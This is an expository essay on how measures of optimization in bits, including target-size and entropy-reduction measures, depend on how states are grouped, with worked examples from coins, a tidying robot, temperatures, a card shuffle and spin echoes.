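# How measured optimization depends on the coarse-graining of the state space

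## States, partitions and measures of optimization

In the study of agents and goal-directed systems, optimization is the movement of a system towards states that rank high by some criterion, or from a wide range of states into a narrow one. On some accounts, examples include a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, a tree growing and a crew building a house. Since 2008, several writers have proposed ways to measure optimization in bits.

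All of these proposals start from a set of possible states, and someone has to decide what counts as one state. Describing a gas by its temperature and pressure, for example, groups together an enormous number of arrangements of molecules. Physicists call this grouping coarse-graining. If the number of bits depends on the grouping, a claim such as "this process performed 20 bits of optimization" is incomplete unless the speaker specifies the grouping. A version of this problem arose earlier in physics, where E. T. Jaynes argued that entropy depends on the variables an experimenter chooses.

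### States and how to group them

If we toss three coins and record the faces in order, there are eight possible results, from TTT to HHH. In a model that contains only the three faces, each result is a microstate, meaning a complete description of the system at one moment, at the finest level the model allows. A finer model that also included the coins' positions on the table, temperatures and scratches would split HHT into a vast number of microstates.

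A partition, or coarse-graining, divides the microstates into cells so that each microstate is in exactly one cell. Grouping the coin results by number of heads gives four cells: TTT alone, the three results with one head, the three with two heads, and HHH alone. Each cell is a macrostate, a set of microstates that someone has chosen to treat as the same. Splitting cells produces a refinement, such as dividing the one-head cell by which coin shows the head. Merging cells produces a coarsening, such as "at most one head" and "at least two". In practice the cells usually correspond to something a person can observe at large scale, but Alex Altair (2022), in *Introduction to abstract entropy*, points out that any subset of states could in theory serve as a macrostate. On a Rubik's Cube, "one move away from solved" is a macrostate with 12 microstates.

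A measure gives each set of states a size. For the coins, the measure can be the number of states in the set, so the four cells have sizes 1, 3, 3 and 1. When some states are more likely than others, the measure can be a probability distribution. The distribution an outcome is judged against is called the reference distribution.

The target of optimization comes from a state ordering, which ranks the states from worse to better. If more heads are better, TTT is at the bottom, HHH is at the top, and HHT ties with HTH and THH. Altair (2023), in *Introduction to optimization*, requires the ordering to be transitive and to cover every pair of states, with ties allowed. The ordering doesn't specify how much better one state is than another, so it contains less information than a utility function. It also doesn't have to be held by any mind; for a space probe rolling around in a crater, the ordering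 is "lower is better".

In the coin example, tied states happen to form the same four classes as the partition by number of heads, so the ordering and the partition are easy to confuse. The ordering defines success, while the partition determines which differences between states the description keeps. Someone could prefer more heads but record only whether the first coin landed heads or tails.

### The size of the target

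Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, set out the measure that most later proposals modify. Take the state that the process reached. Collect all states that rank at least as high, add up their measure, and divide by the measure of the whole space. The result is the share of the space that would have been at least as good, and minus its base-2 logarithm is the optimization power in bits:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ measure of states at least as good as x / measure of all states ]

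Each extra bit of optimization halves the size of the target. A process that exerts 20 bits can hit a target of about one in a million, since 2²⁰ is a little over a million. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms would make a car, let alone one as good as the Corolla, so the Corolla represents a great deal of optimization even though better cars are possible.

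With three fair coins, and more heads ranked higher, the measure gives the following.

| Heads | Microstates | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | TTT | 8/8 | 0 |
| 1 | TTH, THT, HTT | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 2 | HHT, HTH, THH | 4/8 | 1 |
| 3 | HHH | 1/8 | 3 |

Two heads out of three earn only one bit, because half of all the possible results are at least that good.

The formula needs two inputs besides the state, and both have caused argument. One is the measure. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) interprets it as a prior describing how probable the outcomes would be without optimization. Matt MacDermott (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, makes this explicit with a default distribution, so two bits of optimization power mean that the default probability of doing at least this well was one in four. The choice of default can matter a lot. Altair considers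 a rocket that carries a sample back to Earth from another planet. One could compare its arrival with a uniform distribution over the whole volume of space containing both planets, with only the outcomes that release the same amount of energy from the fuel, or with only the orbits of that energy that pass through the launch site. The more one builds into the reference distribution, the less surprising the arrival becomes.

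In the discussion under MacDermott's essay, one reader objected that if you know everything about a system, nothing in it is an optimizer, because no outcome will surprise you. The reply was that the calculation measures how surprising the outcome would be if no optimizer were at work, rather than how surprising it is given everything you believe. I think this is the right reading of Yudkowsky, but it leaves open what the world would look like without the optimizer. Another commenter thought that finding the right default was the entire problem.

 

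Measured optimization also depends on the ordering. If the ordering can be chosen after the fact, any system can be counted as a powerful optimizer by declaring whatever it did to be the goal. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that lands in a random-looking sequence over 30 flips, where a mind might have wanted exactly that sequence. The proposed safeguard is to treat attributing a goal to a system as worthwhile only if the goal, together with the description it makes possible, is shorter than a description without it. Isolating the effect of a partition therefore requires fixing both the target and the reference distribution beforehand.

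Altair keeps Yudkowsky's quantity under the name absolute optimization and adds a second one for change. Write p(≥x) for the reference probability of all states at least as good as x. The absolute optimization of x is log₂ [1/p(≥x)], and the relative optimization in going from x to y is the difference between their absolute values:

Ω(y|x) = log₂ [ p(≥x) / p(≥y) ]

Going from HHT to HHH scores log₂ [(1/2)/(1/8)], or 2 bits, and going back scores −2 bits. A move between tied states, such as TTH to THT, scores 0 bits. A move from the worst state scores the same as the absolute measure of the state it reaches. Altair compares the absolute measure to a voltage, where only differences between points have physical meaning and the zero is a convention.

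The difference matters because three fair coins that nobody interferes with score about 0.82 bits on average by the absolute measure (the average of the table's rows, weighted by probability). *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a follow-up to MacDermott's essay, includes the formal requirement that the average be zero when expected utility has not changed, which Yudkowsky's measure fails. The average can also be higher for an action with lower expected utility than for one with higher expected utility. Both failures are to be expected of a measure that uses only the ranking of outcomes, and neither is related to coarse-graining.

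*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) defines a related measure, which scores a system by how far it raises the probability of a rare but valid region of possible histories above the probability under a passive baseline. "Valid" might mean viable for an organism or grammatical for a text. The region is defined as a union of cells, so computing the score requires first choosing a partition.

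### Many starting states, few end states

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) starts from a system's behaviour over time instead of the rarity of an outcome. On this account, an optimizing system tends to evolve from any point in a broad set of configurations, the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller target set, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. A program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent qualifies, because it still converges on the same answer if someone overwrites its current estimate during the run. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap that keeps water inside a bottle does not qualify either, because the water starts and ends in the same set of configurations.

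Flint treats an optimizer and the thing it optimizes as one system, whose states are physical configurations even when the process is a computation. For the square-root program, the target set contains every arrangement of the computer's atoms in which certain memory cells hold the right number, so a single answer corresponds to a huge number of microstates. A target set is "small" relative to the basin, so comparing the two requires a measure, just as Yudkowsky's comparison does. Flint applies the same test to the whole universe, which drifts towards maximum entropy. Nearly all of its possible configurations are already at or near maximum entropy, so the target is almost as large as the basin and the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system.

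To turn convergence into a number of bits one needs a measure of spread, and the usual choice is Shannon entropy, from information theory:

H = Σ p log₂ (1/p)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and p is the probability of each. A switch that is either on or off has an entropy of 1 bit if the two states are equally likely, about 0.08 bits if it is on 99 per cent of the time, and zero if it is always on.

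Daniel C's *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* connects Flint's picture to a reduction in entropy. Before the process runs, an observer is uncertain which of many configurations the system occupies. Afterwards, the probability is concentrated on a few. If X is the state before and Y the state after, entropy falls by H(X) − H(Y). For example, three fair coins have eight equally likely microstates, so their entropy is 3 bits. A machine that turns every coin to heads reduces it to zero.

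The fall in entropy cannot extend to a whole closed system, because under reversible physical laws its distinct microstates have distinct successors, so many states cannot become one. Daniel C concludes that optimization lowers the entropy of a subsystem, and lists three ways to offset the decrease. The agent can release waste heat into the environment, store a record of the subsystem's earlier state in its own memory, or use up information it already shares with the subsystem. Unless the coin machine records the coins' initial arrangement, it must release a little heat into the room.

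Entropy can fall even when a controller has no information about the initial state. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* uses a guessing game to explain a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd. A computer picks a random string of five bits, and a player enters another. If the two match, the computer outputs all zeros; otherwise it outputs its original string. A player who sees nothing can reduce the entropy of the output from 5 bits to about 4.94. A player who sees the whole string can reduce it to zero. By the theorem, any reduction beyond the best a blind policy could achieve is at most the mutual information between the player's action and the initial state, which is the number of bits of information one carries about the other.

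### Where the two measures part

For the machine that turns every coin to heads, the target-size measure and the entropy drop both give 3 bits. If the machine instead turns every coin to tails while the target remains heads, entropy still falls by 3 bits, but the final state, TTT, scores zero on the target-size measure. The entropy drop is the same because entropy depends only on the probabilities of the states, not their ranking.

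Optimization can also occur while entropy rises. Suppose that the coins start at TTT, with certainty, and a machine shakes them until at least two show heads, so that the four acceptable results are equally likely. Entropy rises from zero to 2 bits, yet three of the results rank 1 bit above the starting state and the fourth ranks 3 bits above it. Entropy also stays at zero when a known HHT changes to a known HHH, which is worth 2 bits of relative optimization, because both states are certain. Altair, who works with single deterministic trajectories, mentions this as a difference from Flint in the discussion of MacDermott's essay.

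The two ideas are still closely related. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* cites a result by John Wentworth that splits the maximization of expected utility into two parts, one that lowers entropy and one that makes the world resemble a particular model. The entropy drop measures only the first part. Yudkowsky describes the target-size measure as a kind of negative entropy relative to a preference ordering, and gives the example of a switch that decides whether the world survives. Forcing the switch into the right position means getting rid of one bit of entropy, perhaps as a photon of waste heat, so total physical entropy does not go down. The outcome still improves relative to the ordering, because people care about the switch and not the photon.

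That example already relies on dividing the world into differences that matter and differences that do not, and there is more than one way to do this. Altair observes that the number of times one can cut a state space in half is an objective property of the space, but the choice of where to cut is arbitrary. For example, the states of a box of balls divide equally well into those with an even number of balls and those with an odd number. If two people agree on the target and the reference distribution but group the microstates differently, how much of the optimization each reports comes from the system, and how much from the partition?

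## How the partition changes the measured size of a target

Two people who agree on the target and the reference distribution can group the microstates very differently and still report the same number of bits, as long as they never put better and worse states in the same cell and they weight each cell by the total weight of its microstates. Their numbers differ when someone weights the cells another way, which replaces the measure, or mixes better and worse states in a cell, so that the cells no longer mark exactly where the target ends.

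### When the grouping makes no difference

Let p be the reference distribution over microstates, and let U(x) be the set of states at least as good as x, so that the score of x is −log₂ p(U(x)). Suppose we group the microstates into cells that contain only tied states. We can then rank two cells by comparing any state in one with any state in the other. Let P(C) be the total probability of the states in cell C. Using only the cells, we compute the score of a state x in C from the total probability of all cells at least as good as C.

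Together, those cells contain exactly the states in U(x). If y is in U(x), every other state in y's cell ties with y, so the whole cell ranks at least as high as C and belongs in the sum. Conversely, any state in a cell that ranks at least as high as C is at least as good as x, so it is in U(x). No state is in two cells, so nothing counts twice:

Σ P(D), over cells D at least as good as C = Σ p(y), over states y in U(x) = p(U(x))

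If each cell carries the combined weight of its states, a target made up of whole cells has the same share of the total weight as before, so the logarithm of that share is also the same. Relative optimization, the difference between two such scores, doesn't change either. For example, grouping the outcomes of three fair coin flips by number of heads gives cells with weights 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and three heads still scores 3 bits.

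If only one target matters, the rule against mixing can be relaxed so that each cell only has to lie entirely inside or entirely outside the target. Suppose the target is at least two heads and the only cells are "at most one head" and "at least two". The upper cell mixes HHT with the better HHH, but it still has weight 1/2, so the target still scores 1 bit.

The same reasoning applies to a change of coordinates. Altair notes in a footnote to *Introduction to optimization* that the measure used along the axis "doesn't actually matter", because stretching or shrinking the axis without reordering the states does not change the probability mass of each set. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter wanted a score that splitting or merging states would not change, and suggested asking how rare the result would have been under the distribution before optimization.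 If utility is normally distributed beforehand and the optimizer gains one standard deviation, the prior chance of doing at least that well was about 0.158, or about 2.65 bits. Others pointed out that this was Yudkowsky's measure.

### Counting cells instead of weighing them

Yudkowsky's *Optimization* allows counting states as a shortcut in discrete spaces. This is correct when the states have equal weight, as the eight coin results do. After grouping, the states no longer have equal weight, so counting them gives different answers.

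| Heads | Share by weight | Bits | Share by counting cells | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/8 | 0 | 4/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 7/8 | 0.19 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 4/8 | 1 | 2/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 1/4 | 2 |

Counting overstates the score for one head, understates it for three and happens to be right for two. The size of the error follows from the definitions:

counted bits − weighted bits = log₂ (average weight of the cells in the target / average weight of all cells)

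For three heads in three flips, the target is a single cell of weight 1/8. The average cell weighs 1/4, so counting cells gives one bit less than using their weights. The difference grows with the number of flips. Thirty heads in 30 flips is worth 30 bits by weight, but there are only 31 possible numbers of heads, so counting cells gives log₂ 31, or just under 5 bits.

An example from the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* illustrates the same point with only two cells, a tidy room and an untidy one. The owner is nearly certain that the room would be untidy without a tidying robot, and gives "tidy" a probability of 1/2048. When the robot tidies the room, it scores log₂ 2048, or 11 bits. Counting cells instead of using their probabilities would give it 1 bit.

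Counting would give 11 bits again if we divided "untidy" into 2,047 kinds of mess and left "tidy" whole. If we instead divided "tidy" into 2,047 arrangements of neatly shelved books and left "untidy" whole, the robot would score less than a thousandth of a bit, even though nothing about the room or the robot had changed. By choosing how finely to split each category, we can bring the score as close as we like to any positive number.

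Another commenter in that discussion gave an extreme example, a list of outcomes that starts with "the laws of physics continue unbroken" and then adds a huge number of ways of breaking them. If we measure optimization by counting outcomes, anything that prefers the first one is a superb optimizer. With a million ways on the list, a stone would score about 20 bits for lying still. The commenter concluded that a measure of optimization has to be relative to some prior over outcomes, and that people who try to do without one end up making an equivalent choice while pretending it is objective. That seems right to me for counting cells, which amounts to giving each cell the same prior probability. Under a prior that gives broken physics almost no weight, the stone scores almost nothing, however long the list is.

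The weights on the states also need a source. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) considers numbering the states from worst to best so that their ranks can be averaged over time, but calls this an "unjustified hack", much like assuming a uniform distribution when the probabilities are unknown. It proposes instead a reference agent, which may do nothing. When that agent is paired with the environment and started from a fixed distribution, the transition probabilities determine how likely each state is at each later time. For a deterministic setting without probabilities, however, the essay uses the number of possible states instead, so the score depends directly on what counts as one state.

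### Cells that straddle the target

Careful weighting doesn't help if the cell boundaries are in the wrong places. Suppose the target is at least two heads from three coins, but the observer records only the first coin. Half of the eight results are in the target, so the true score for reaching it is 1 bit. The partition has two cells of weight 1/2. The heads cell contains three results in the target (HHH, HHT and HTH) and the tails cell contains one (THH). Since each cell also contains results outside the target, the observer has to decide how to count them.

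An outer approximation includes every cell that contains at least one qualifying result. Here both cells do, so the approximation covers the whole space and the score is 0 bits. An inner approximation includes only cells that lie entirely inside the target. Neither cell does, so the share is zero and the score is infinite. Even with the right target and the right weights, the observer can conclude only that the score is somewhere between zero and infinity.

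In general, write T for the target, T_in for the union of the cells inside it, and T_out for the union of the cells that overlap it. Since T_in ⊆ T ⊆ T_out, the shares must come in the same order, and taking minus the logarithm reverses it:

−log₂ p(T_out) ≤ −log₂ p(T) ≤ −log₂ p(T_in)

The shares p(T_out) and p(T_in) differ by the total weight of the straddling cells. If that weight is zero, the bounds are equal and the invariance result applies. Refining the partition can only narrow the gap or leave it unchanged, because pieces of inside and outside cells stay inside and outside, while pieces of a straddling cell may lie entirely inside or outside the target.

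| What the observer records | Cells | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coin | 2 | 0 | infinite |
| First two coins | 4 | 0.42 | 2 |
| All three coins | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of heads | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Recording the first two coins and recording the number of heads both give four cells, but only the number of heads gives the exact answer. A description with more cells does not guarantee a better measurement unless it subdivides the old cells or has boundaries near the edge of the target.

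Coarse cells also limit how much optimization an observer can confirm. Any nonempty union of cells weighs at least as much as the lightest cell, so the lower bound cannot exceed minus the base-2 logarithm of that cell's weight. Suppose a machine turns 30 coins to heads, the target is all heads, and the observer records only the first coin. The true score is 30 bits, but the observer's lower bound is only 1 bit and the upper bound is infinite.

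The observer could recover the exact score by multiplying each cell's probability by the fraction of that cell in the target, then adding the results. With the first coin alone, the sum is (1/2 × 3/4) + (1/2 × 1/4) = 1/2, or 1 bit. But finding those fractions requires the microstates, which the partition was supposed to make unnecessary.

Ranking the cells by their average quality doesn't solve the problem either, because it changes the target. Results that begin with heads average two heads and the rest average one, so "first coin heads" becomes the better cell, and reaching it earns 1 bit. This matches the score for at least two heads only by coincidence. The target is now a head on the first coin, so HTT earns the full bit, although it has one head and would earn only 0.19 bits if results were ranked individually by their number of heads.

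A small change in how an observer ranks a cell near the target's edge can change the score a lot if the cell has a high probability, even if the cell doesn't straddle the edge. *Optimisation Measures* proves that Yudkowsky's measure is discontinuous, because when a slightly worse state improves until it ties with the state reached, its entire probability joins the target. Suppose the state reached is HHT, and HTT comes to be as good as two heads. The share of states at least as good as HHT rises from 4/8 to 5/8, and the score drops from 1 bit to 0.68. If the observer treats all three one-head results as a single cell and promotes them together, the score drops to 0.19.

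*Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* defines macrostates in a way that avoids straddling. The macrostate of a configuration is the set of all configurations at least as good as it, and the paper measures the "work" of optimization by the difference in entropy between two such macrostates. These sets are nested, so they are not cells of a partition, and the edge of the target always coincides with the edge of one of them.

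The same essay argues that quantifying optimization requires specifying a configuration space, an event space, a probability measure and the objective functions. A partition can determine the event space, which is the collection of sets that have probabilities. If the observer records only the first coin, the event space contains the two cells, their union and the empty set. The target "at least two heads" isn't in this event space, so it has no probability, only lower and upper bounds.

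### Temperatures and other continuous quantities

Suppose a room could be at any temperature in a 40-degree range, with equal weight on intervals of equal width, and that temperatures closer to 20°C are better. A thermostat brings the room into the best cell. With cells 1 degree wide, the best cell has 1/40 of the weight and the thermostat scores log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits. With cells 0.1 degrees wide, it scores log₂ 400, or 8.6 bits. Each further decimal place adds 3.3 bits, without limit, so measuring the temperature more precisely appears to improve the thermostat.

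However, the target has changed, because "the best cell" means within half a degree of 20°C in the coarser partition and within a twentieth of a degree in the finer one. If the target is kept at within half a degree, it covers ten of the finer partition's 400 cells, and the score is again 5.3 bits.

One can also hold the ordering fixed and score the temperature the room actually reached. If that is 20.03°C, the temperatures at least as close to 20 form an interval 0.06 degrees wide, which is 0.15 per cent of the range and gives a score of 9.4 bits. With cells centred on 20, an observer can credit 5.3 of those bits if the cells are 1 degree wide and 8.6 if they are 0.1 degrees wide. Cells of 0.01 degrees place the score between 9.2 and 9.6 bits. As the cells shrink further, the measured score converges on 9.4 bits, which does not depend on the partition.

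The exception is a room at exactly 20°C, for which the score grows without limit. A reader of Altair's draft asked about the related puzzle that any particular number drawn from a continuous range has probability zero. Altair replied that the score uses the mass of a whole stretch of the ordering, which is positive everywhere except at the extreme point, and that landing exactly on that point would be infinitely surprising. No real thermometer could confirm that a room is at exactly 20°C, so in practice any finite score for it reflects the thermometer's resolution.

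In a continuous space, weights cannot be determined by counting states. The full temperature range contains infinitely many temperatures, and the one-degree interval around 20 contains just as many, because stretching that interval by a factor of 40 matches its points one to one with those of the full range. The ratio of the two counts is therefore undefined. One can instead assign a measure directly, or divide the range into finitely many cells and count those, which assigns a measure indirectly.

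The indirect route can mislead, because cells that are equal on one scale are unequal on another. Suppose a machine cuts square tiles with sides of up to 10 cm, smaller tiles are better, and it has just cut one with a side of 5 cm. If we divide the possible sides into equal steps, half of them are at least as good, so the tile scores 1 bit. If we divide the possible areas into equal steps, only a quarter are at least as good, because the tile's area is 25 cm² out of a maximum of 100 cm², so it scores 2 bits. The order of the tiles is the same in both calculations, but equal steps of area put less weight on small tiles. If we had kept the original weights when we changed scales, the tile would have scored 1 bit on both, as Altair's footnote implies.

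### How much depends on the measure

Most of the apparent dependence on the partition comes from changing the measure. Measured optimization falls by one bit for the coins and ten bits for the robot, and rises by one bit for the tile, because someone counted cells instead of using the reference distribution. Once the distribution and the target are fixed, the partition matters only through the cells that lie partly inside the target, and the observer can reduce the uncertainty from those cells by dividing them further.

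This fits the terminology of Dovetail, a research group that studies optimization and agents. Its page on *Order-theoretic optimization* notes that an ordering is enough to establish whether a system is climbing, but that comparing how strongly two systems climb typically takes more structure, such as a probability measure. Dovetail's glossary accordingly uses "bits" only for state spaces that have a probability measure. Dovetail does not mention a partition in either requirement.

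The theorem assumes that the distribution over microstates is fixed before anyone chooses the categories. In practice, hardly anyone has a distribution over the microstates of a bedroom. People first choose categories such as "tidy" and "untidy" and then judge how probable each one is, so the categories may well influence the judgement.

### The objection to "all possible states"

Yudkowsky's formula divides by the measure of the whole space, but a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* doubted that one can talk coherently about "all possible states". Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* had raised a concrete version of this objection in 2008. One wrote that search spaces often have no natural limit, and that enlarging a space doesn't necessarily make a problem harder. For someone trying to compress the human genome, it probably makes no difference whether the search covers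 programs up to one gigabyte or up to ten. But if we count programs and keep the same set of acceptable ones, the larger space adds about 72 billion bits to the score.

One reply in 2008 was to use a Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to outcomes that short programs can produce. Very long programs then contribute so little that the cutoff hardly matters, although the weights depend on the choice of programming language. Yudkowsky answered a related complaint, about landscapes with one hill or many, by saying that he was only integrating over a measure, not describing how hard the space is to search.

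The later commenter also worried that the measure does not track how hard an outcome is to achieve. If one button produces the best possible world and the button beside it produces a taco, the two are equally easy to press, yet their scores differ enormously. A taco is also easy to get in Berkeley but hard to get in a desert. The commenter conceded that a non-uniform prior over states could reflect that difference, but then the amount of optimization, supposedly a fact about the world, would depend on somebody's probabilities.

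The reply used the example of the tidying robot, whose score rises as the owner becomes more confident that the room would stay untidy without it. Anyone uncomfortable with imagined alternatives can run a controlled experiment by setting up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without, and recording what happens each time.

I think this answers the objection to the list of states, but only for the weighted version of the measure. A state that never occurs without the robot has no weight in the baseline, so leaving it off the list or splitting it into a thousand varieties doesn't change the total. The worry about whose probabilities to use is harder to dismiss, but if the set-up is repeatable, the experiment lets us use observed frequencies instead of opinions. These frequencies are less reliable for rare outcomes, which are the ones strong optimizers produce. If the room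 stays untidy in all of 1,000 independent trials without the robot, the observed frequency of "tidy" is zero and the formula gives infinity. The trials only support the conclusion, at 95 per cent confidence, that the probability is below about 0.3 per cent and the robot's optimization is at least 8.4 bits.

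## How the partition changes a measured fall in entropy

Using the right weights settles most disagreements about the size of a target, but not disagreements about entropy. Two observers can agree on the probability of every microstate before and after a process, count the microstates in every cell correctly, and still disagree about whether entropy fell. In an isolated system with reversible laws, the disagreement comes entirely from information that their partitions leave out.

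### Reversible laws conserve volume

A reversible law gives different microstates different successors, so the present state determines the past as well as the future. If the number of microstates is finite, such a law only rearranges them.

Classical mechanics has infinitely many microstates, each consisting of the position and momentum of every particle. Physicists call the space of all of them phase space. By Liouville's theorem, a region of phase space keeps its volume as the states in it evolve. For one particle with position x, momentum y and energy E(x, y), the equations of motion are

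dx/dt = ∂E/∂y and dy/dt = −∂E/∂x

The rate at which a small region grows, per unit of volume, is the sum of its stretching in the two directions:

∂(dx/dt)/∂x + ∂(dy/dt)/∂y = ∂²E/∂x∂y − ∂²E/∂y∂x = 0

Any stretching along one axis therefore comes with an equal squeeze along the other. Suppose a puck slides without friction, starting somewhere in the first metre of a track at a speed between 0 and 1 metre per second. Ten seconds later it could be anywhere in the first 11 metres, but at any one point its possible speeds span at most 0.1 metres per second, because only a puck with about the right speed could have got there. Someone who records only position is now much less certain where the puck is, while someone who could follow position and speed perfectly would have lost no information.

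The theorem holds for volume in phase space but not for volume in the space of positions alone. Šafránek, Aguirre and Deutsch (2019), in *Classical dynamical coarse-grained entropy and comparison with the quantum version*, also require every part of phase space to have the same weight per unit of volume. Otherwise the number of microstates in a region would change as the region moved, even though no state had appeared or vanished.

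### Entropy on a partition

Suppose an observer knows the probability pᵢ of each cell and the number of microstates in it, Vᵢ, but can't tell the microstates in a cell apart. The observer then gives each of them the probability pᵢ/Vᵢ. The Shannon entropy of this evened-out distribution is what Šafránek and colleagues call observational entropy:

S = Σ pᵢ (−log₂ pᵢ + log₂ Vᵢ)

The first term measures the uncertainty about which cell the system is in, and the second measures the average uncertainty that remains once the cell is known. If the observer knows the cell, only log₂ V is left, where V is the cell's volume. This is Boltzmann's entropy. For example, if four identical particles all start on the left side of a box and later there are two on each side, the second macrostate has six times the volume of the first, so the entropy rises by log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

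The quantum version is older. *On the generic increase of observational entropy in isolated systems* (Nagasawa, Kato and colleagues, 2024) recounts that John von Neumann introduced it because the entropy now named after him stays constant while an isolated gas expands, although thermodynamic entropy rises.

The measured entropy S of an isolated system never changes under the finest or the coarsest partition. On the finest partition, every cell has volume 1 and S is the ordinary Shannon entropy. A reversible law only rearranges the probabilities among microstates, so S stays the same. The coarsest partition has a single cell with probability 1, so S is always the logarithm of the total volume. If we measure optimization by the fall in entropy, only an intermediate partition can show any optimization of a whole isolated system.

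For every other partition, S lies between these two constant values. Merging cells never lowers S, because the observer spreads the same probability more evenly, so S is lowest on the finest partition and highest on the single cell.

Some intermediate partitions also give no change in entropy. *Quantum coarse-grained entropy and thermalization in closed systems* (2018) points out that if the cells correspond to values of a conserved quantity, such as energy, observational entropy stays constant for every starting state.

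### Eight positions in a deck

Suppose a deck has eight cards, in positions numbered 0 to 7 from the top, and the microstate is the position of the ace. A perfect riffle shuffle cuts the deck in half and interleaves the halves, leaving the top card on top. It sends positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 2, 4 and 6, and positions 4, 5, 6 and 7 to 1, 3, 5 and 7. It sends no two positions to the same place, so it is reversible.

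At the start, the ace is equally likely to be in any of the top four positions. After one shuffle, it is equally likely to be in position 0, 2, 4 or 6.

| Cells | Before (bits) | After (bits) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every position separate | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| {0,1} {2,3} {4,5} {6,7} | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| {0,2} {4,6} {1,3} {5,7} | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| {0,2,4,6} {1,3,5,7} | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| {0} {7} {1,2,4} {3,5,6} | 2.69 | 2.69 | 0 |
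| All positions together | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With neighbouring pairs as cells, the ace starts in {0,1} or {2,3} with probability 1/2 each. Identifying the cell takes 1 bit, and finding the ace within it takes another, so S is 2 bits. After the shuffle, all four pairs are equally likely, so identifying the cell takes 2 bits and S is 2 + 1 = 3 bits.

With the cells {0,2}, {4,6}, {1,3} and {5,7}, the ace is in {0,2} or {1,3} before the shuffle and in {0,2} or {4,6} after it. Both times the two possible cells are equally likely and each contains two positions, so S is 2 bits before and after the shuffle.

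If the two cells are the even and odd positions, the ace starts in each cell with probability 1/2 and each cell contains four positions, so S is 1 + 2 = 3 bits. After the shuffle, the ace is certainly in an even position, so the first term drops to zero and S is 2 bits. An observer who records only whether the position is even or odd will conclude that the shuffle removed one bit of entropy from an isolated system.

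The fifth partition groups together the positions a card passes through under repeated shuffling, such as 1, 2 and 4. The ace never leaves its group, so the group is a conserved quantity and the entropy can't change.

The fall for evens and odds is possible because the starting distribution contained information that this partition leaves out. The ace was certainly in the top half, but the observer's evened-out distribution gives all eight positions the same probability. The shuffle moves the top half into the even positions, which the observer can distinguish from the odd ones.

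We can measure this hidden information, K, as the entropy on the chosen partition minus the entropy on the finest one. Because the second quantity never changes under a reversible law,

change in S = K after − K before

K is never negative, so S can fall by at most the initial hidden information. For evens and odds, K falls from 1 to 0. For neighbouring pairs, it rises from 0 to 1, because the final distribution is confined to even positions and each pair contains one even and one odd position.

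If the starting distribution is uniform within every cell, K is zero and entropy can't fall. Nagasawa and colleagues give this result for quantum systems, and add that entropy stays constant only if the final state is also uniform within the cells. *Thermodynamic Speed Limits in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2026) attributes the rise in observational entropy to information that the macroscopic description loses, since the microscopic evolution is reversible.

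Large falls are also rare when the dynamics bear no relation to the partition. Nagasawa and colleagues consider 128 quantum bits and a measurement so coarse that the smallest outcome has a volume of 2⁹⁰, out of a total of 2¹²⁸. For any initial state, the probability that a random reversible evolution leaves the entropy at or below 124 of the possible 128 bits is less than 2⁴⁰ × e^(−2⁴⁴), which is effectively zero. The dynamics can lower the entropy reliably only if they match the hidden information, as the shuffle happens to do for evens and odds.

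### Spin echoes

Information hidden by a partition can also become visible in it again. A second shuffle changes the ace's possible positions from {0,2,4,6} to {0,1,4,5}, and the entropy measured on neighbouring pairs falls from 3 bits back to 2. Physicists have produced the same loss and recovery in the laboratory with the magnetic moments of atomic nuclei.

In *Spin Echoes*, Hahn (1950) put liquids such as glycerine in a strong magnetic field and applied a short radio pulse. The pulse tips the hydrogen nuclei, which behave like tiny magnets, so that they rotate together and induce a signal in a coil. The field is slightly uneven, so some nuclei rotate faster than others. Their directions spread out and the signal disappears. Hahn then applied a second pulse, in one case half a millisecond after the first. After another equal interval, the signal reappeared without any further pulse.

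In a simplified model, the second pulse reflects the direction of every nucleus, so one that was 30 degrees ahead of the average is now 30 degrees behind. This puts the faster nuclei behind the slower ones. Each nucleus still rotates at the same speed as before, so the faster ones catch up and all the nuclei align again at the same moment.

Lavis (2004), in *The Spin-Echo System Reconsidered*, simulated 500 such magnets that start aligned and rotate at different constant rates, with a reflection at time 100. Lavis divided the angles and the rotation rates into 100 intervals each to form the cells. Entropy on these cells rises as the magnets fan out, then falls after the reflection and returns to its starting value at time 200. The entropy of the exact distribution is constant throughout.

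In *Consistent thermodynamics for spin echoes*, Anastopoulos and Savvidou (2010) first compute entropy from the directions of the magnets alone, and it rises and then falls. The fall disappears when they include the positions of the molecules in the macrostate. Entropy then stays constant through both phases, apart from effects such as friction-like relaxation that make it rise. The field strength at each place determines how fast a magnet there rotates, so even when the directions look random, order remains in the correlation between direction and position.

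Lavis's cells include the rotation rate, which depends on position, but entropy still rises in the simulation because the cells are too wide to preserve the correlation for that long. Two magnets in the same rate interval can differ by 0.005 radians per unit of time, so by time 100 they can be half a radian apart, or about eight angle intervals. If the rate intervals were a hundred times narrower, magnets in the same interval would still be within a tenth of an angle interval of each other, and the entropy on these cells would hardly rise. Whether the echo counts as a fall in entropy therefore depends on which variables the observer includes and how finely they are divided.

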